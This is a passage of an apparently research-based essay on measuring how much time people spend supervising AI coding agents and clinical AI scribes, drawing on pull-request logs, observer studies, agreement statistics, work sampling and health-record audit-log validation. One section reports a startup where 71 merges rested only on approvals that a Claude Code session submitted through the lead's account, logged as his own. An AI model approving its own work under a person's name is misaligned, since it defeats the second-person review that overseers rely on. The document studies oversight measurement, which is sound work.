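Outside researchers had related problems with the same kind of analysis. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 by writing questions for Claude to answer about each one. The results depended on how the questions were worded, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well on a public dataset produced misleading categories on the real conversations.

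The vendor also can't see what happens to the work afterwards. A customer's agent may appear to act alone while an employee uses another program to check everything it produces. So the 73% figure could understate the share of work that somebody eventually checks, even if it overstates human involvement during the work.

### Hours before a merge

For software, much of that later checking happens through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that other people can comment on, approve and merge. Sites such as GitHub record when each step happens, but the time from opening to merging is not necessarily the time people spend reviewing.

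Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, from December 2024 to July 2025. Of those that were merged, 57.7% took six minutes or less. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In that time, a reviewer might have read for two hours, or for five minutes after a long meeting. It's also possible that nobody read the changes, since bots also post comments and merge changes, and the records don't show whether a merge was automatic.

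Much of the delay in merging or closing a pull request depends on the repository, the project that receives the change. Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in this time lay between repositories, after accounting for the change and the agent. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tried to predict the time to merge from what is known at submission. The model explained 12% of the variation, and its predictions were off by 24 hours on average. The paper notes that the time also reflects reviewers' availability, automated checks and the project's procedures.

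Very short gaps look more informative. In a comparison within the same repositories, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, versus 2.9% of human ones. Even then, the developer may have read the code carefully before opening the pull request.

More recent data from companies suggest that reviews are taking longer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used Jellyfish's records from 718 firms and found that review times, revisions and comments all increased after firms adopted agents. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the paper's November version, which separates the wait for a reviewer (up 59.9%) from active review (up 58.5%). Separating the two helps, but active review presumably still measures the time between recorded events, so it would include nights,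 meetings and time the code's author spends on fixes. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, which makes it more likely that people did more reviewing, though not necessarily 58.5% more.

### Comments and reviewers

Studies of comments on agents' pull requests seem to contradict each other. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, and inferred that reviewers engaged more actively with these pull requests. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found very little feedback on most pull requests that developers wrote with AI. The table combines their figures for contributors with different amounts of past work on the project.

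| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | Average comments | No outside human review or comment | Average days to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 3.3 | 1.7% | 2.4 |
| A developer working with an agent | 19,263 | 0.3 | 79.0% | 0.4 |
| A developer, with no agent detected | 140,042 | 2.8 | 19.8% | 3.1 |

Part of the gap between the top two rows probably comes from which account opens the pull request. Russo explains that Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer's comment asking Copilot to fix something therefore counts as outside feedback, but the same request to Claude Code usually stays in the terminal, so the pull request shows no reviewer.

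The choice of who counts as a reviewer can reverse a result. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. Whether agents' work received more or less independent review than human work depended on whether that developer counted as independent. By their measure, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the level for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. Older figures may therefore understate how often humans now review agent pull requests.

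*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 Copilot pull requests with public session data. People did not intervene in 58% of them, and where they did, the median was two exchanges. Someone who read the whole change and found nothing wrong would leave the same record as someone who never opened it.

### When an agent approves

Even an approval from a named person may not mean that the person read anything. Manji, the technical lead at the London startup Bashi AI, studied the company's records in *Who Approved This?* (2026). From October 3, the company's rules required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main codebase. Of the next 263 merges, excluding those by a dependency-updating bot, 71 rested only on an approval that a Claude Code session had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as ordinary approvals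 by Manji, who kept no record of which ones reflected a personal decision.

The median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company began tightening its rules in late September. The team had also started merging changes one at a time, reorganised its tests and worked through a backlog, so Manji doesn't treat the increase as a measure of review.

Counting approvals can also be misleading. GitHub cancelled 106 of them when the proposed change was updated, and in 29 of those cases the update only brought in the latest version of the main codebase. One engineer said that approving an unchanged proposal again took "close to zero effort", but the new approval looks the same in the log as one that followed an hour of reading.

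On October 14, an engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. That averages 75 seconds per review, though the length of the reviews suggests more careful work. One of the company's two engineers told Manji that AI agents read the changes, run the tests and draft such reviews, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post. GitHub's record would be the same whether that checking took most of the afternoon or only those ten minutes.

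## Observing supervisors in person or through screen recordings

An observer can find out some things that a log doesn't show, such as how long the Bashi AI engineer spent checking before the eight quick approvals. In a *time-motion study*, an observer follows a worker and records what they do and for how long, using fixed categories.

### Writing the categories

Categories should not overlap, and together they should cover the whole session, so that the minutes add up to the elapsed time. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) has a usable set for coding agents. The researchers recorded ten developers working with GitHub Copilot and assigned every moment to one of 14 states, such as writing a prompt, reading source code, testing on the command line or being idle. Watching the agent work and inspecting its changes before accepting or rejecting them are separate states. They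 counted momentary actions, such as approving a command or stopping the agent, instead of timing them.

None of the 14 states is "waiting", so a developer staring at a progress indicator would probably count as watching the agent. Researchers could avoid this by recording what the person is doing separately from whether the agent is running, which the agent's log shows to the second. The observer then only has to judge whether the person did anything useful while the agent ran. A single judgment for each run would be too coarse, since the developers Park and colleagues observed switched between monitoring and waiting within the same run.

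Borderline cases need written rules. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for fixing errors in the assistant's code, so readers can decide whether to count it as oversight time. A pilot session will turn up more such cases. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, the observer practised in a pilot, and the team settled its definitions before collecting any data. After that, the observer logged every ambiguous moment for the team to discuss.

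### Schedules and simultaneous activities

The observation schedule can bias the result as much as the choice of categories. The observers in *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery* worked in two-hour blocks from Monday to Saturday, at the times when nurses thought they were most likely to be teaching patients. This is a sensible way to see a lot of teaching, but it would overstate the share of a nurse's week spent on it. Observing developers only when they have agents running would similarly overstate the share of their week spent on oversight.

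During a session, observers usually tap a tablet to mark when each activity starts and stops. They also need a rule for recording two activities at once. The tablet software in *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol of a trial with trainee doctors, required observers to record at least one activity at all times and allowed them to record more. *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians* is stricter and counts multitasking only when the observer can plainly see both activities overlap.

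Whether observers can record two activities at once matters a lot for background monitoring. In the invented hour from the first section, the developer spent 30 minutes on a report and 2 minutes glancing at the agent. If the agent's window stayed open beside the report, a generous observer might count all 32 minutes as both report work and monitoring, which would bring the hour's total to 92 minutes. An observer who could select only one activity at a time might count the glances as report work. It is safest to allow both labels, require visible evidence for each, and publish the overlap separately.

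### Testing whether observers agree

Two observers who label the same recording will agree on some of it by luck, especially if one category fills most of the session. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, it is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that agreement beyond chance could be:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of segments on which the observers agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

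Suppose two observers cut a 50-minute recording into 100 half-minute segments and mark each one as "reviewing" or "other".

| | Observer B: reviewing | Observer B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A: reviewing | 12 | 8 |
| Observer A: other | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 segments, so Po is 0.84. Each marked 20% of the segments as reviewing, so Pe is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.84. On the usual scale that counts as "moderate" agreement, but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how doctors read scans, notes that the scale's bands are arbitrary.

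A high kappa doesn't guarantee accurate totals. In the example, both observers recorded exactly ten minutes of reviewing, although they disagreed about which ten. If observer B had instead marked all 20 of A's reviewing segments and six others, kappa would rise to 0.83, but B's total would be 13 minutes against A's 10. A study that measures time should therefore publish the observers' totals alongside kappa.

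Training helps observers label activities consistently, though not perfectly. The 23 observers in *Assessment of Inpatient Time Allocation Among First-Year Internal Medicine Residents* had four hours of training, then labelled an eight-minute video of actors with a median kappa of 0.67. During the study, pairs of observers covered 10% of shifts together and reached 0.74. Two researchers on Qiao and Haque's team both labelled the same 20% of the recordings, reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha (a related measure), and divided up the rest.

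### Continuous watching or random looks

Continuous observation takes at least an hour of an observer's time for every hour of work. *Work sampling* takes less time. The observer notes what people are doing at random moments, and the share of observations in which someone is reviewing is an estimate of the share of time they spend reviewing. The moments should be random because fixed intervals might line up with a regular pattern in the work, for example if an agent tends to finish every ten minutes.

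| Method | What it captures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous observation | The length and order of every activity | One observer follows one person, who knows it |
| Work sampling | Shares of time across many people | It gives no length for any single activity |
| Labelled screen recordings | Detail that a second person can check | Nothing off the screen appears |
| Labelling by the worker afterwards | What the person was thinking about | Nobody else can check it, and memory fades |

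*Assessing Program Efficiency*, a study of a rural mental health service, cites earlier findings that continuous observation is more reliable than work sampling or self-reports. *Labor Resource Use for Endoscopic Gastric Cancer Screening in Japanese Primary Care* used work sampling instead, because it is less tedious for observers and suits work that people do between other tasks. Work done between other tasks is a fairly good description of supervising AI agents.

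The number of looks depends on the share, p, and on the acceptable error, e. For 95% confidence, the formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

To estimate a share of about 9% to within 2 percentage points, a study needs 3.84 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.0004, or about 787 looks. The result would still be fairly rough, since 9% of an eight-hour day is 43 minutes and the range from 7% to 11% runs from 34 minutes to 53. Halving the error would take four times as many looks. The formula also requires a guess at the share being measured. A pilot can supply one, and the cautious choice is 50%, which raises the number of looks to 2,401.

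All of this assumes that the looks are independent, but looks at the same person are not. Someone who reads every line of an agent's code will be recorded as "reviewing" far more often than a colleague who never reads any. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by a *design effect* of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of looks per person and ρ is the correlation between looks at the same person. *Assessment of a novel scanner-supported system for processing of child health* assumed a design effect of 1.25, which raised its sample from 120 observations to 150.

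For AI supervision, the correction could be far larger. Suppose a researcher looks at ten people 79 times each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 8.8, so the 790 looks are equivalent to only about 90 independent ones, and the error grows from 2 points to about 6. More looks at the same ten people would barely help, because even an infinite number would be equivalent to no more than 100 independent ones (10 / 0.1). With 200 people, six looks each would be enough to bring the error back to about 2 points. *Assessing the precision of a time-sampling-based study among GPs* describes a similar study, in which more than 1,000 doctors answered text messages for one week each.

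If the ten people are the whole team and nobody wants to generalise beyond them, the differences between them no longer add uncertainty to the estimate. Differences between days still add uncertainty, because observations from the week before a release will resemble one another, just as observations of the same person do.

### METR's labelled recordings

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks that 16 developers did in their own projects. It found that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers usually recorded their screens, and METR had 128 of the recordings labelled by hand. The labelled recordings covered 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks.

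The labels have a resolution of about ten seconds and use 27 categories in eight groups: writing code, testing, reading and searching, managing the project's files and set-up, prompting AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and idle or miscellaneous time. METR wanted labellers who could program and had used the agent in Cursor, the AI code editor that most participants worked in. It planned to check one submission in ten against its own labels and offered a $250 bonus for accuracy.

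The labels still missed some short activities. When a developer alternated between reading and writing code, labellers had to label the whole stretch as writing if writing took up more than half of it. Reading got its own label only if it lasted roughly 30 seconds or more. If a developer kept pausing for a few seconds to check a line, the labels would therefore show only writing.

METR then removed tasks on which it found cheating, tasks whose recording was broken for more than 10% of its length, and tasks where the recorded time and the time the developer reported differed by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours. Developers were allowed to use AI in 44 of the recordings.

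The 20% filter is the most worrying one for measuring oversight time. METR had told developers to report only their active time. If a developer left the recorder running and made lunch while the AI worked, the recording would be much longer than the reported time, and the filter could remove it. The filter could also remove a recording that was too short because the developer stopped the recorder and then checked the changes on his phone. The remaining sessions may therefore contain less waiting, idling and off-screen checking than the developers' ordinary work. The average length of a recording hardly changed, from 67 minutes to 68, so the filters didn't simply remove the long sessions.

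METR labelled the shorter recordings first in order to finish more of them, so few long sessions were included. The labelled recordings averaged 67 minutes, compared with two hours for tasks in the whole trial. Many developers also chose not to record small changes they made after a colleague's review.

With AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time prompting the AI, and less of their time than usual writing code and looking for information. The 9% average includes the 16.4% of recordings in which the developer never prompted an AI model. If those recordings contained no reviewing, the share in the rest was closer to 11%.

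Idle time, when nothing happened on the screen, was somewhat higher with AI allowed. Developers may have spent part of it waiting for the AI. One developer told METR that he went on Twitter while the AI generated code, and if he did so on his phone, the recording would show nothing. Developers may also have spent part of it thinking about what the AI had written, so the true share of time spent on oversight could be several percentage points higher than the labeled share.

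These figures apply to the tools of early 2025. One participant said he was "never waiting for more than like 20 seconds", but most people who use agents in 2026 sometimes wait longer.

### Programmers who labelled their own sessions

An observer can't tell a programmer who is checking a suggestion from one who is planning the next function, since both are looking at the screen with their hands still. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by asking the programmers. They studied an early version of Copilot, which suggested code as people typed. The 21 programmers each spent up to about 20 minutes on a task, with an average of 12 minutes. Immediately afterwards, a labelling tool played back a recording of the session in short segments, each running from one logged event to the next, such as from when a suggestion appeared to when the programmer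 accepted it. The programmer labelled each segment with one of 12 states.

The programmers produced 3,137 labels, or about 149 each. They spent an average of 22.4% of the session checking suggestions and 4.2% waiting for them. All the states involving Copilot, including writing prompts and editing its suggestions, accounted for 51.5% of the session.

The share of time people spent checking varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 between observations made at random moments in the same session, which is the value used in the sampling example above.

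The labels also showed how much checking a simple log would miss. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion straight away and planned to check it later. In those cases, they accepted the suggestion an average of 3.25 seconds after it appeared, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and Bansal's team included the later checking. Treating acceptance as the end of the review would have left out nearly four-fifths of the review time.

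Self-labelling has its own limitations. Each segment could have only one label, and typing took priority, so a programmer who checked a suggestion and then wrote some code had to label the whole segment as writing. In another 353 segments, covering 6.5% of session time, the programmers chose "I don't know", mostly because the video was unclear. Programmers may also have distinguished checking from thinking in different ways, and there was no second observer to resolve the differences.

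The method would need changes to work for agents. A segment between two logged events lasted a few seconds with the 2022 version of Copilot, but an agent can run for half an hour without the person touching anything. It would be better to divide such runs into fixed slices of about a minute. Memory is a harder problem, because the researchers kept the tasks short so that people could remember what they had been thinking.

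### Recordings of agent supervision

Several researchers have watched people supervise agents since then, but few were trying to measure time. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 developers using an agent on 33 real issues to learn how they worked with it and where communication failed. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 professionals who thought aloud as they worked on their own tasks.

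Qiao and Haque's team measured how much time ten developers spent watching an AI agent work. In March 2026, the developers added features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. The researchers divided them into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. The groups spent between 11% and 38% of the session watching the agent, and the average over all ten developers was about 19%.

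The five developers who explained their work best watched the agent for a larger share of the session than the other five, by 16 percentage points. Groups of five are too small to show that watching helps people understand their work. When the researchers compared developers by tests passed instead, the gap in watching time was 5.5 points, and leaving out one developer who watched for 39.6% of the session cut it to 1.1.

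Chen and Qiu's team recorded 16 screen reader users, most of them blind, working with Copilot. Participants spent an average of 43.9 minutes on programming-related activities, including 11.7 minutes reviewing what the assistant had produced and 7.5 minutes on prompts. A screen reader presents code one piece at a time, so sighted developers would probably review faster. The study still supports the finding about late checking, because participants spent about as long reviewing code in the editor after accepting it (2.5 minutes) as before (2.6 minutes).

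| Study | People and tool | Checking | Waiting or watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 21 programmers, Copilot suggestions | 22.4% | 4.2% waiting |
| Becker and colleagues | Up to 16 open-source developers, mostly Cursor | 9%, including clean-up | 4% waiting |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 screen reader users, Copilot | 27% of programming-related time | No comparable figure |
| Qiao and colleagues | 10 developers, Copilot's agent | Split among several states | 19% watching |

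The almost fivefold difference in the last column may reflect differences between the studies as well as a real increase over the year in the time people spend waiting on AI. Some increase is likely, because agents run for longer than they did in early 2025. But METR's labellers had a category for waiting on AI output and none for watching it work, while the 2026 study had a category for watching and none for waiting. A developer who sat and looked at a busy agent would therefore count as waiting in METR's study and as monitoring in the 2026 study. The tasks also differed, since METR's participants worked on projects they knew intimately and the 2026 participants worked on projects they had never seen.

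### How observation distorts the picture

People probably behave better than usual when they know someone is watching. METR's labellers had a category for unrelated activities such as watching YouTube, but developers who are recording their screens for a research group have an obvious reason to avoid such activities, and may watch the agent instead. Observation would then overstate the time spent watching the agent and understate both waiting and background monitoring, the components that logs capture worst. Thinking aloud may also lead people to check things they would normally let pass.

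A screen recording doesn't show where the person is looking. Qiao and Haque's team warn that recordings can overstate monitoring time when someone leaves the agent's window open but looks elsewhere, and understate reading time when someone reads code without moving the mouse. Eye tracking can show where a person is looking, but not what they are thinking.

Labelling is also slow, which is largely why the samples are small. AI models could make it much faster. In *The Invisible Mentor* (2025), a model that extracts people's actions from video took an average of three minutes to process recordings of 10 to 50 minutes. It looked at one frame every five seconds, so it could easily miss a two-second glance at an agent. Before relying on such labels, a researcher should have people label a random sample of the recordings, then check the kappa and compare the total minutes, as with any new observer.

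## Checking logged time against observers in health care

Hospitals have the longest record of testing logs against observers, largely because they already had the logs. American health record systems must keep an *audit log*, which records every user action and its time. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022) traces the requirement to the 2005 Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The logs are meant to show who opened which patient's record, but they also show roughly when a physician was at the computer. Researchers have used them for years to study whether computer work contributes to burnout.

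Even in health care, most researchers don't check logged time against observers. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies from mid-2019 to the end of 2021 and found that only eight reported any validation. Some of those eight validated other things, such as which patients a clinician had treated, and only one compared logged computer time with an observer's record.

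### A clinic visit, step by step

In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022) studied whether a new display of patient data saved time for primary care physicians at Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California. Before relying on logged times, they had observers time 101 visits to nine physicians at three clinics, then compared the observed time of each step with the logged time.

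| Step | Visits compared | Mean difference (minutes) | Median difference (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in starts | 101 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Check-in ends | 101 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Medical assistant logs in | 76 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Medical assistant logs off | 79 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Physician logs in | 76 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Physician logs off | 72 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

A positive number presumably means the observer's time for the step was later than the log's. Check-in has the largest differences because the two methods timed different moments. The observer noted when the patient went to the front desk and when they left it, while the log recorded when staff began the check-in on the computer.

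The averages are close, but times for single visits are much noisier. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes for the physician's login and 1.9 for the log-off. If the login and log-off errors are independent, the logged length of one session has a random error of about 2.4 minutes, more than the roughly two minutes that the new display seemed to save in short appointments. Averaged over 400 visits, the random error would shrink to about seven seconds. The log could therefore compare large groups of visits quite well, but it couldn't show whether the display had saved time in a particular visit.

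Some steps do not appear in the log because nobody touches the computer during them. Yan and colleagues call these "black holes" and measured them from the observers' notes.

| Step missing from the log | Mean length (minutes) | Variation explained by the staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant takes patient to the room, then logs in | 0.73 | 12% |
| Medical assistant logs off, then leaves | 0.51 | 7% |
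| Physician enters, then logs in | 2.62 | 62% |
| Physician logs off, then leaves | 0.82 | 11% |
| Physician leaves, then patient leaves | 2.72 | 39% |

The log therefore misses about 3.4 minutes of the physician's time in the room, a large part of a 15-minute appointment. It may miss more, because the paper's text gives 4.6 minutes for the gap between entering and logging in. The table's figure of 2.62 minutes seems more likely to be correct, since the text also gives a range of about half a minute to 2.6 minutes for the average gaps.

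To fill each gap, the researchers drew a random value from the lengths the observers had recorded. This gives a sensible average across many visits, but it can be wrong for individual physicians, whose habits explained most of the variation in how long they took to log in. Suppose one physician always talks for five minutes before logging in and another logs in after thirty seconds. Drawing from a shared pool would underestimate the first physician's time before login and overestimate the second's.

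After this correction, the log-based measures differed from the observations by less than 0.8 minutes. But the test was rather easy, because the researchers had examined the visits with the largest discrepancies by hand and changed their rules to fit them. They were therefore partly testing the method on the data they had used to build it. They later ran the method on 7,474 other visits, apparently without observers. Testing it on a second set of observed visits would have been more convincing.

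### Matching the clock is easier than matching attention

A log can record the start and end of a session correctly and still overstate how long the person used the computer. If a physician logs in at 10:03, spends nine minutes examining the patient, and logs off at 10:18, the log will match the observer's record of both times, but the physician used the computer for only six of the fifteen minutes. Yan and colleagues warn that their logs may overstate computer time in this way.

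An idle threshold is meant to remove such gaps, but it can remove far too much. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared logs with screen recordings for 31 clinicians at a Stanford children's hospital, covering 91 "provider-days" (one clinician's use of the record on one calendar day).

| Median minutes per day | Log | Screen recording |
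|---|---|---|
| Logged in | 61 | 63 |
| Active | 10 | 47 |

The logged time in the first row comes only from login and logout times, with no idle threshold, and it was within 15 minutes of the recorded time on 83.5% of days. For the second row, the researchers used a threshold of one minute and counted any longer gap as a single minute. With this rule, the log showed about a fifth as much active time as the recordings.

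Some of that gap comes from how broadly the researchers defined active time when they reviewed the recordings. They counted a clinician as inactive only if the pause lasted until the system locked the screen, which took between 5 and 15 minutes, so someone who left for four minutes and came back counted as active throughout. The true figure is probably between 10 and 47 minutes, and the study can't narrow it much further.

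Multiplying logged time by a constant would not correct the log. Sinha and colleagues found that each extra minute of logged active time went with 1.9 extra minutes of observed active time, but multiplying the logged median of 10 minutes by 1.9 gives only 19 minutes. On at least a quarter of the days, the log showed no active time, and multiplying zero still gives zero. The size of the error also depended on the job. Senior physicians had a median of 5 active minutes in the log and 38.5 in the recordings, compared with 51 and 125 for the group of hospitalists and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners). The second group's median was therefore about ten times the senior physicians' in the log, but only about three times in the recordings. The second group contributed only 11 days, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a manager who ranked staff by the log could be badly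 misled.

Total logged-in time correlated more closely with observed activity than the log's own "active" measure did (0.95 against 0.72), partly because the system locks unattended screens. Coding agents lack this safeguard, and developers leave sessions open for days.

Other comparisons, which measured the length of a visit, have found smaller gaps. I.M. Matters (2017) summarises a study of primary care physicians in which the log-based estimates were two minutes shorter than in-person observation and three minutes shorter than audio recordings. The average logged visit lasted 15 minutes, so the log may have missed 12% to 17% of a typical visit. Conversation before the physician logs in could easily account for that. Sinha and colleagues also cite studies of eye clinics, where the log came within three minutes of the observed time for 77% to 80% of appointments.

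### Which threshold, and per what?

Hospitals have not agreed on how long a pause must be before logged time stops counting as active. According to a review by Rule and colleagues, the software company Epic stops counting after 5 seconds without a click or keystroke. Cerner, a competitor, counts time as active when actions are less than 45 seconds apart, or when a minute has more than 15 keystrokes, 3 clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Researchers who process the logs themselves have used thresholds from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents*, for example, used 5 minutes. Of the 58 studies in the review that reported active time, 24 neither described their rule nor cited a description.

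The best threshold may depend on the task. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, by Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, describes a program that analyzes screen recordings to identify the clinician's task and detect changes on the screen. On 86 minutes of real recordings, it identified the broad task 94% of the time. Its estimates of active time were better for reviewing test results, where the screen changes visibly, than for writing notes. A program like this could help researchers set a separate threshold for each task, although it would still have difficulty detecting when someone is reading a motionless page.

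Researchers have made more progress on deciding which measures to report. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use* (Fong, Iscoe and colleagues, 2022) used five standard measures: total time in the record, time outside scheduled hours, and time on notes, inbox messages and orders. Each was scaled to eight hours of scheduled patient time to compare part-time and full-time physicians. For example, a physician who sees patients for 24 hours a week and spends 18 hours in the record has a scaled total of 18 / 24 × 8, or 6 hours. The median total among 173 primary care physicians was 5.62 hours. The typical physician spent 29% of record time on notes and 11% of record time outside scheduled hours.

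Definitions of "after hours" work still vary. Rule and colleagues found seven time windows in use, with start times ranging from 5:30 to 7:30 in the evening.

### What emergency department logs leave out

In *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, Rotenstein and Molina (2024) discuss a study of 79 emergency physicians whose logs showed a median of 6.82 minutes in the electronic health record per patient. An earlier study using observers found 6.5 minutes. Rotenstein and Molina take the similar results as a sign that logs are usable in emergency departments, but they note that researchers generally think logs understate the work there.

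One reason is that the logs count only active use of the record, and emergency physicians spend much of their time on procedures and very sick patients. Another is that the logs can't measure time spent on the trackboard, a screen that lists the department's patients with their results and pending tests. Earlier research found that the trackboard was the second-largest use of record time over a shift.

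That makes the close match between 6.82 and 6.5 a little suspicious. If the log leaves out such a large component, its figure should be well below the observers' figure. Perhaps the observers' figure also left out the trackboard, or perhaps the two groups of physicians worked differently. A comparison between different people at different hospitals can't show which explanation is right. The Sutter and Stanford studies are stronger evidence because they applied both methods to the same work.

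People who run several AI agents often have something like a trackboard, a window that shows which agents are working and which need an answer. Checking this window is oversight, but doing so produces no prompt or approval and isn't part of any one agent's session.

### Using observers and logs for different hours

A study can also use observers for part of the day and logs for the rest. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, an observer followed 20 physicians for one shift each and found that they spent a median of 34.1% of it, or 156.5 minutes, at the computer. The observer could not follow them home, so the researchers used logs for the next 48 hours or until the next shift. With an idle threshold of one minute, the logs added a median of 1.3 hours, roughly a third of the physicians' total computer time.

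The combined figure of 29.8 minutes of computer use per scheduled hour adds observed time to logged time, which are measured slightly differently. The observer could count a physician who was reading without clicking, while the log stopped counting after a minute. If this cutoff missed as much time as it did at Stanford, the physicians did considerably more than 1.3 hours of work after their shifts. However, some of that work may have concerned patients from earlier shifts, which would inflate the combined figure.

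### When AI drafts the note

Hospitals have recently begun using these methods to study a simple form of AI supervision. An *ambient scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check before it enters the record.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii for three months and collected logs and surveys. The log figures cover only the 45 who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes.

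| Measure | Before | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Logged time in notes per day | 66.2 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| Logged after-hours work per day | 27.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes |
| Clinicians reporting 8 or more hours a week outside clinic | 25 of 79 | 6 of 79 |
| Clinicians reporting 3 hours or less | 36 of 79 | 62 of 79 |

According to the logs, the scribe saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. After-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, but the drop was not statistically significant. In the surveys, most clinicians reported saving hours a week.

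Part of this gap may be misjudgment, as Harvey and colleagues suggest, but the two measures also differed before physicians started using the scribe. The logged 27.5 minutes a day comes to about 2.3 hours over five days, while the survey answers imply an average of at least 3.4 hours, even if everyone in the lowest group did no work outside clinic. The definitions also differ. On weekdays, Epic's after-hours measure starts at 5:30 pm, so a physician who finished clinic at three and wrote notes until five could report two hours of extra work and have none in the log.

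The log may also exaggerate the time saved on notes, because a scribe replaces typing with reading. Epic's five-second threshold, if it still applies, captures typing well but reading badly. If a physician who used to type for six minutes now reads the draft for four minutes and edits it for one, she has saved one minute, but the log could show a saving of almost five. So the trial probably counted the editing of drafts and missed much of the checking. In a sample of 494 notes, clinicians said that 84% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text and 21% needed none, but those figures don't show how long the clinicians spent reading.

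Observers avoid most of this problem. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), observers timed 535 consultations by 12 Dutch general practitioners, over two days without a scribe and two days with one. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation with the scribe. The doctors said they had to review and adjust nearly every draft, and the observers presumably counted that as documentation. Most of the doctors also felt they spent less time on notes, which matches the direction of the measured change.

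The length of the consultation did not change significantly. A few doctors explained that they used to type while patients undressed for an examination, and now they just waited. A log of time in notes would have shown that doctors spent less time on notes, but not that they spent some of the time saved waiting.

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a similar result from a simulation. The share of the encounter spent on documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2%, but the whole encounter, including time spent reviewing and editing the draft, was not significantly shorter.

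*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that documentation during the shift took 72.6 seconds less per patient with an AI scribe, after adjusting for differences between patients. That would save about 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients. But the figure excludes work after the shift, when emergency physicians do much of their computer work. If they left more of the checking of the AI's notes until then, the delay would appear as time saved.

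A before-and-after comparison can also include changes that would have happened without the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter among scribe users, and from 5.0 to 4.7 among physicians without one. The drop was 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, larger among scribe users. The Hawaiian trial had no comparison group, so some of its time saving may have been unrelated to AI.

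### Applying this to AI agents

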